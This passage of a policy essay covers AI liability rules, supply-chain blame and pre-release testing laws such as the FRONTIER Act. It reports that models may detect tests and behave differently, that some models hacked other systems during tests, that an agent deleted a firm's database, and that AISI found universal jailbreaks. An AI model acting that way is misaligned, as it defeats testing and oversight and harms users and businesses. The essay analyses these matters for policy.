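| Hospital bills and lost wages after dangerous medical advice | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if doctors recognise and certify it |
| Damage to a laptop that its owner uses for work and at home | Yes |
| Family photographs deleted by an agent | Yes, if the owner suffers a financial loss and cannot get them back free of charge |
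| A company's customer database | No |
| Money lost because a chatbot invented a refund policy | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself |

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Europe under the new rules, neither PocketOS nor the car-rental firms that used its software could have claimed under the Directive. They would have had to rely on contract or negligence law instead. The Directive therefore does little about the damage that agents do to businesses.

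### One injured user's claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Germany launches an app in 2027. A German software company built the app's assistant on a model from an American developer. A customer has a long conversation with the assistant about her blood-thinning tablets, and it eventually tells her to double her dose. She does, and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Her lost earnings and other costs come to €60,000.

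She first has to decide whom to sue. The software company made the product, and the developer made a component of it. The pharmacy chain also counts as a manufacturer if the app carries its name. Because the developer is outside the EU, she may also be able to sue its importer or authorised representative. The Directive bars companies from limiting their liability to her by contract, even if the app's terms of use say that nobody is liable for medical advice. National law cannot cap that liability either, whereas SB 3444 would have removed some developers' liability for the largest disasters.

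She then has to give the court enough facts to make her claim plausible. Screenshots of the conversation and her hospital records are probably enough. At that point she can ask the court to order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for long conversations and earlier customer complaints. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can restrict who sees trade secrets, but it can require the companies to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If a defendant fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume the product was defective.

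If the companies cooperate, she still has to prove the defect, but the Directive gives her several ways to do so. A court must presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes, and telling a patient to take a dangerous dose may be similar enough to count. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.

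Failing that, she can argue that technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. She does not have to explain how the model works, and she then needs to show only that a defect is likely. This could help a lot in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true. It may help less in Ireland, where civil courts already ask only whether something is more likely than not.

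Causation should be easier for her to prove than in a negligence case, where the unreliability of filters counts against the claimant. Here a court must presume the causal link once she has established a defect and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it. Internal bleeding is a typical result of taking too much blood thinner.

The companies can try to rebut each presumption, and they have several other defences. They might argue that the harm came from information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip, which wrongly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy customer would reply that her injury came from software that stopped working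 safely in a long conversation. Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas it expresses, and European judges may find it just as hard to apply. If they treat a chatbot's answers like advice in a newspaper, the Directive will protect people harmed by chatbots far less than its inclusion of software suggests.

The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence fails if the most advanced knowledge available anywhere would have revealed the defect, even if the developer didn't have that knowledge. OpenAI said publicly in 2025 that safety training can degrade in long conversations, which would make the argument difficult for any developer in 2027. Member states can remove this defence for particular types of product.

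As a component maker, the developer can escape liability by proving that the software company's design or instructions caused the defect. But it cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release if a software update under its control introduced it. A court can reduce the customer's compensation if her own negligence contributed to the harm, for instance if she used a jailbreak to get past a refusal. If an outsider had exploited a security weakness in the app to change its advice, the court would not reduce her compensation.

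### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

If the app carried only the software company's name and the pharmacy chain had simply recommended it, the chain would probably not count as a manufacturer. The customer would have to sue the chain under national negligence law, for example because its staff had ignored complaints about the app. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

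The proposal would still have required claimants to prove that someone was at fault, rather than creating strict liability. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, if the claimant showed that this was reasonably likely and that the output caused the damage. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

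The proposed rules would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. A job applicant whom an AI system rejected because of her race has no claim under that Directive, and neither does a company whose database an AI agent deletes. Both could have used the proposed rules in a national negligence case. The rules would also have eased the filter problem, because a claimant would not have needed to prove outright that better care would have changed the answer. Without the proposal, people can still bring these claims, but they must do so without its help on proof and under 27 different sets of national rules.

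### Proposals in the United States

On 18 March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, nearly 300 pages long. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office presented it as a way to turn President Trump's order for a single national AI rulebook into law, and contrasted it with "AI amnesty".

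According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft bill would let people bring negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. It covers financial and reputational harm as well as injury, psychological anguish and property damage, including losses that the EU leaves out. Claimants who challenge a product's design often have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is a serious obstacle in AI cases because no known design would reliably stop many of the jailbreaks. The bill would remove this requirement where a design was "manifestly unreasonable".

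The draft would also impose joint and several liability where a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, so the victim could recover the whole loss from either one. Courts would not enforce contract terms that waived people's rights or unreasonably limited liability. The draft would override certain state AI laws but let states offer greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg advised clients not to assume they could drop their state compliance programmes.

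Similar bills have appeared in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, or SB 3590, would let people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Senator Rachel Ventura's SB 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), has much the same structure. SB 3261, by contrast, would require large developers and chatbot companies to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection, and the state's attorney general to set up a way to report safety incidents, according to Legilist's summary, *SB 3261* (2026). The summary describes no strict liability rule, but the plans and reports could still help injured people show what a company knew and had promised to do. The bill was still in committee in May 2026, when the Senate extended its deadline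 for the second time in a month, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. She said in a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, that it would hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties have the most to gain from such a law. If a rented agent breaks into another company's systems, that company has no contract with the supplier to rely on, whereas the business renting the agent can negotiate one.

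On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026: *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress the following month. They are preparing bills that cover company liability, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. Trump could veto those bills, and he has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

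### Dividing the loss along the supply chain

Making developers pay is simplest when the developer is the only company involved. The pharmacy case involves three companies, and each may have contributed. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model became less cautious in long conversations, but the developer did not tell its customers. Suppose also that the software company had turned off a filter for questions about doses because it slowed the app down, and that the pharmacy chain had left the assistant running after receiving two similar complaints.

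One way to divide the loss is to make each company answer for what it could have changed. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh provide much of the basis for this approach in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). They study the same many-hands problem as Gardhouse and colleagues, and call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". In the pharmacy case, the developer could have retrained the model or warned its customers, the software company could have kept the filter on, and the pharmacy chain could have switched the assistant off.

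Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, sorts these choices in more detail. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and continuing care after release. The last layer is especially useful here because the pharmacy chain did not build or configure the assistant but failed to act once it knew about the problem.

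A test based on control also has a weakness, because companies partly decide how much control they have. A developer could choose not to monitor how customers use its model and then say that it never saw the failures. Arrangements like Amazon Bedrock's have good privacy reasons, but a rule based only on actual control would reward companies for choosing not to monitor. Courts would do better to ask what control a company could reasonably have kept.

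Suppose the court assigns 40 per cent of the blame to the developer, 40 per cent to the software company and 20 per cent to the pharmacy chain. If all three can pay, the customer gets her full €60,000 under any system. If the software company is bankrupt, how much she gets depends on whether liability is joint and several.

| | All three can pay | Software company bankrupt, each liable only for its own share | Software company bankrupt, joint and several liability |
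|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | €24,000 | €24,000 | €40,000 |
| Software company pays | €24,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Pharmacy chain pays | €12,000 | €12,000 | €20,000 |
| Customer recovers | €60,000 | €36,000 | €60,000 |

In the last column, the two remaining companies split the missing €24,000 in proportion to their blame. In practice, the customer could collect all €60,000 from the pharmacy chain and leave it to recover what it could from the developer. That is hard on a company with 20 per cent of the blame, but otherwise the customer, who had the least control, would bear €24,000 of the loss. The European Union chose joint and several liability for this reason.

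Contracts can change who pays in the end. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The EU Directive would stop a company from using such a term against the injured customer, but it is much less clear whether the Directive would stop the developer from using one to recover its €40,000 from the pharmacy chain. The Directive lets the smallest software makers agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover the cost from them, but it gives small deployers no such protection.

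The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a deployer could also ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer is independently liable.

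The AI LEAD Act, the Blackburn draft and the Illinois product liability bills all treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially changes a system or deliberately misuses it. This only partly fits the principle of control. The pharmacy chain ignored complaints, but it did not substantially change the system or deliberately misuse it, so claimants would need another ground, such as ordinary negligence, to hold it liable.

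A New Jersey bill, A5607, would impose liability largely without regard to who controls the model. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* explains that anyone who makes a chatbot available would be liable for injuries to its users, even after taking all reasonable care. A small shop that added a rented chatbot to its website could therefore be liable for a model it had no way to inspect. Injured users could easily identify someone to sue, but the shop might not be able to pay them or recover the money from its supplier. The bill, introduced in October 2026, was before an Assembly committee.

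Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy take another approach in the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced the same month, which covers hacking by agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Each test concerns something the company can control, but the developer's test depends on what is reasonable, so it would bring back many of the difficulties of negligence law.

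### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical settings that make up the model, so anyone can download a copy, run it privately and retrain it. If someone finds a serious jailbreak in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change the model for everybody or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot replace or recall the copies people already have.

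If duty follows control, most of the developer's duty arises before release. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how easily other people can remove the refusals, and decide not to publish the model if they can do so very easily. After release, control passes to the people who run the copies. This can benefit deployers. A hospital, for example, can inspect an open-weight model, retrain it for its own purposes and keep patients' records on its own computers, but it should also carry more of the responsibility if it does any of this badly.

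The European Union rules partly follow this pattern. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others legally becomes its manufacturer. The original developer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release. It is also not liable for a missing security update if supplying or installing the update is beyond its control. But a court would still have to decide whether a model was defective from the start if anyone could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. The user who removed them would be at fault, but the removal would also have been foreseeable.

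The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a commercial product, the business is liable for defects in it and the original author is not. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who shares a small program, but it is harder to apply to a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The Directive treats software as commercial if the supplier provides it in exchange for money, or for personal data used for more than improving security and compatibility. A free model that users run on their own computers may involve neither. Some open-weight licences also restrict what users may do, so models released under them may not count as free and open-source software.

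Strict liability for every downloaded copy would compensate more victims, as long as the developer had money. But it would also make developers pay for uses they could neither see nor stop, years after releasing a model for free, and few companies would publish capable models on those terms. A narrower rule could hold developers strictly liable for dangers they could have found by testing before release, and make the people who later modify a model responsible for their modifications. Some victims would still have nobody to sue, for example if an anonymous attacker had altered the model and disappeared. The Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone, preferably without public money.

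## The case for testing models and stopping unsafe ones before harm

Compensation works best when the victim survives and the company responsible can afford to pay. A court can make a developer cover hospital bills or the cost of rebuilding a database, but it cannot reverse a death, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer. Weil's answer is punitive damages in smaller cases. Supporters of testing instead want somebody to check a model's safeguards before release, keep checking while people use the model, and have the power to withdraw it if the safeguards are not good enough. Governments already regulate airliners and medicines this way.

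A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences, such as a pandemic or a financial crash. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt argues that the organisations building AI are unlikely to install adequate safeguards against such events on their own, because they do not bear the cost of harms spread across a whole society.

This is worse because disasters are rare. Suppose the developer in the Hand example skips its $2 million-a-year fix for ten years. It saves $20 million, and if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong. Its managers will probably have moved on before anyone finds out whether they were reckless, and a rival that paid for the fix will seem to have wasted its money. If the law requires every developer to make the fix, careful developers no longer lose out.

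### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in putting this view into law. Its AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Article 15 of the Act requires them to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, such as by feeding them deceptive inputs. But the Act doesn't define "robust" precisely enough for a tester to decide whether a system passes. Suppose a recruitment system ranks one applicant in 200 differently when she changes the font on her CV. A tester couldn't tell from Article 15 whether that system is robust enough, or how many fonts the company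 should have tried.

The Act leaves such details to technical standards. Those standards were late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay also affects compensation, because until Article 15 applies, an injured person cannot use a breach of it to trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect.

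The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, has most of the duties. It usually checks its own system, with no outside inspector. A deployer must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and monitor how the system performs, and it takes on the provider's duties if it substantially changes the system. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 does not cover them.

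The models behind those chatbots come under the rules for general-purpose models, which already apply. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through appointed experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

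The Commission does not approve models before release. The developer decides whether its own tests are good enough, and the Commission can intervene if it later disagrees. In practice, this mostly limits the EU to withdrawing models that people are already using.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

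Each of these developers would have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see unredacted records and have access to the developer's staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would fix any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether those fixes were adequate. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

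The secretary could suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

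The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A verifier would have no duty to look for failures like the one Megan Garcia alleged or the one that wiped PocketOS's database. People harmed in those ways would still depend on the courts.

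If a verifier found a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency, it would recommend a fix, and the developer would have to respond. But the bill does not itself require the developer to accept the recommendation, and leaves later regulations to set when fixes become compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this system of verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

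The bill's standard may be too easy to meet. A developer would have to reduce risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and carries the $5 million expected loss from the Hand example. Even without the $2 million fix, the benefits are two thousand times the expected loss. A court applying the Hand formula would call the developer negligent for skipping the fix, but a verifier applying the bill's definition literally could pass the model. Hand's test, whether one more precaution is worth its cost, is a better way to judge safeguards. The Commerce Department could partly solve this through its minimum requirements for developers' safety plans.

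Verifiers could also make mistakes, and the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few firms might be willing to do the job, since one missed flaw could bankrupt them. Fathom argues that verifiers would still be accountable for results, because the government could revoke their licences. That threat gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but revoking a licence would not compensate victims. Victims could still sue the developer, which would not get the same immunity.

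Developers would choose and pay their verifiers. A similar arrangement failed in finance before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. To guard against this, the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest and require an annual report to Congress on verifiers' independence. It would also let the department order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings.

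The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if it became law in January 2027, the largest developers might not need a verifier until the second half of 2028.

### The Senate draft and the White House Accord

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

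Under one version of the Senate plan, the commerce secretary could ask a developer, before anyone was hurt, to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Courts face the same question in negligence cases, but an official would have to answer it without an accident to examine. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

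President Trump prefers to leave the job to companies. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. The controls are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems, which several signatories' models had already done during tests.

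After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to check against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

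Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements and gives officials no new power to stop a model. A company that ignores it may face bad publicity, and one that falsely advertises an audit might face a consumer protection case. Even so, the Accord could put outside auditors into six companies more than a year before the FRONTIER Act could, and Congress may learn from those audits which kinds are useful. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this approach with Trump's order in June, which set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release.

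The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who has to act | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers | European Commission | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers, with some duties for deployers | National authorities | Enacted, but main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
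| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | The companies themselves | Promised, with first dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and licensed verifiers | US commerce secretary | Proposed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate duty of care | Developers of the most advanced models | US government, subject to court challenge | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

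The November elections changed the prospects of the American proposals. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

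Trump's veto is still an obstacle. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

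### The dispute over preemption

A federal testing law could replace state laws or add to them. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has drawn more opposition than any other part of Obernolte and Trahan's original draft.

There is a good case for a single national standard. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest state may end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. Several states might also make the same few experts audit the same model. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state regulations and give developers clear rules.

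The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about growth. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but the group of state laws on catastrophic risk is much smaller. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names only three examples of laws the original bill would preempt, in California, New York and Illinois.

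States reply that they have passed laws while Congress has not. According to Roll Call (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". States could then do nothing about new dangers until Congress acted. The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft. They warned that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

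Republicans as well as Democrats have opposed preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the June letter, had a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. It passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary.

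Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed their proposal before the election. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new requirements that developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws and protect children, and the clause does not mention compensation, so ordinary negligence claims and most of the state liability bills would probably survive.

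The July bill's preemption clause, however, would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first federal audits. States might be unable to enforce their own rules on these subjects for months before the federal ones began. Congress could easily avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

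Trahan's revised version would preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This answers Carson's main objection, but it brings back much of the patchwork of state laws that industry wants to avoid. Courts would also sometimes have to decide which of two rules protects people better. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also opposed preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

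A federal floor seems the better choice for now. Uniform rules are most valuable when the right test is known, as it is for seat belt strength. Nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI safeguard, so there is some value in letting Illinois try annual audits while another state tries something else. Duplicate requirements do add costs, but a state could reduce them by accepting a good federal audit in place of its own.

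### What passing a test can prove

All these measures depend on tests, and the main objection to them is that a passed test can give false assurance. In the US government's standard frontal crash test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. The energy the car has to absorb is

*E* = ½ × *m* × *v*²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. At 40 miles per hour there is 31 per cent more energy than in the test, and at 30 there is 27 per cent less. Engineers also know how steel crumples and how seat belts stretch, so they can estimate what will happen at speeds nobody tested. Physics turns one crash into evidence about many others.

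There is no comparable theory for a language model. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. It may have learned to avoid the subject in any form, or only to refuse wordings that resemble its training examples, or it may have refused because it detected signs of a test. The score is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show a tester why the model refused or whether it would still refuse if an attacker rephrased the request.

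The last possibility has a precedent in the car industry. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to do this, but a model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do so more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

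Even an unreliable test provides some information. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and a test catches half of the flawed models and never fails a sound one. About 11 per cent of the models that pass have the flaw, compared with 20 per cent of all models. But the result can still do harm if people read too much into it. If a developer would have offered an untested model to 1 million people but offers a model that passed to 10 million, the expected number of people using a flawed model rises from 200,000 to about 1.1 million.

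Passing a test can also affect who pays for harm. A developer that a jury might otherwise have found careless could cite a licensed verifier's favourable report as evidence of reasonable care. Under the FRONTIER Act, the victim could not sue the verifier for missing the flaw unless the verifier had acted wilfully. A weak test could therefore leave victims worse off than no test, unless courts look at what the test covered.

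### Planning for safeguards to fail

Supporters of testing can reply that people often rely on things they do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Regulators approve medicines mainly on the results of trials that start with a few people and grow, then keep collecting reports of side effects. Each test result only has to justify the next step, not prove that the medicine will always be safe.

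The equivalent for AI is staged access. A developer first offers a model to a small group, watches what goes wrong and then gives more people access. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 100,000 conversations. If early users have 200,000 conversations, the developer should expect about two failures, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. If it skips this stage and users have 200 million conversations, it should expect about 2,000 failures. But the smaller release helps only if somebody notices the failure and has time to fix it.

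The comparison with medicine is weak here because patients in a trial are fairly similar to those who will take the drug later, whereas a developer's trusted early users are not much like criminals. A jailbreak none of the early users would think of can appear within hours of public release. Developers can partly make up for this by paying skilled people to attack the model during the early stages. Staged access also does little for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them.

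Tests also need repeating, because developers update their models and attackers learn new methods. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report it. The Commerce Department could also demand a new assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model. The Accord's auditors have no published timetable for repeat checks.

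Finally, developers and deployers can assume that a safeguard will fail and plan for it. PocketOS would have lost far less if its backups had been on a different volume from its live data and its cloud provider had asked for confirmation before deleting anything. Neither precaution requires predicting what a model will do. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust.

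For larger dangers, the plan has to include a way to shut a model down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, Roll Call reported. Shutdowns would work best for models on a developer's own servers, and only if someone recognised the danger in time. They could also cause harm. If a hospital relied on a model to sort urgent cases, it would need another way to sort them within minutes of losing the model.

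## How fragile safeguards are and how well that can be measured

A court weighing a developer's precautions, a legislature defining a defective product and an official deciding whether to withdraw a model all need to tell a weak safeguard from a strong one. Testers can now rank models by how well they resist a particular set of attacks, and the differences are large. But they cannot yet say how often a safeguard will fail in ordinary use, or how much harm will follow.

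### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In its safeguard tests, staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass safeguards across many harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they found one in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

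Some systems took far more effort to break than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, using an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's work, gave two more comparisons.

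| What AISI compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same model on different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

These differences help explain why public reports about jailbreaks conflict. A company can truthfully say that its new model resists jailbreaks on biology questions, and somebody can post an offensive answer from the same model a few hours later.

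More capable models are not necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). It attributes improvements in safeguards mostly to the money and effort some companies have put into them. If that is right, a developer usually can't blame a weak safeguard on the state of the science.

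Davies calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold figure compares only two models and depends on what AISI's experts already knew. Seven hours may be enough to stop a curious teenager, but a professional can do that work in a single day and then share the jailbreak with thousands of people. AISI also warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate real risk, since the measurement does not show whether a novice could use the answers. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may soon be a less useful measure of a model's safety.

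### The FAR.AI leaderboard

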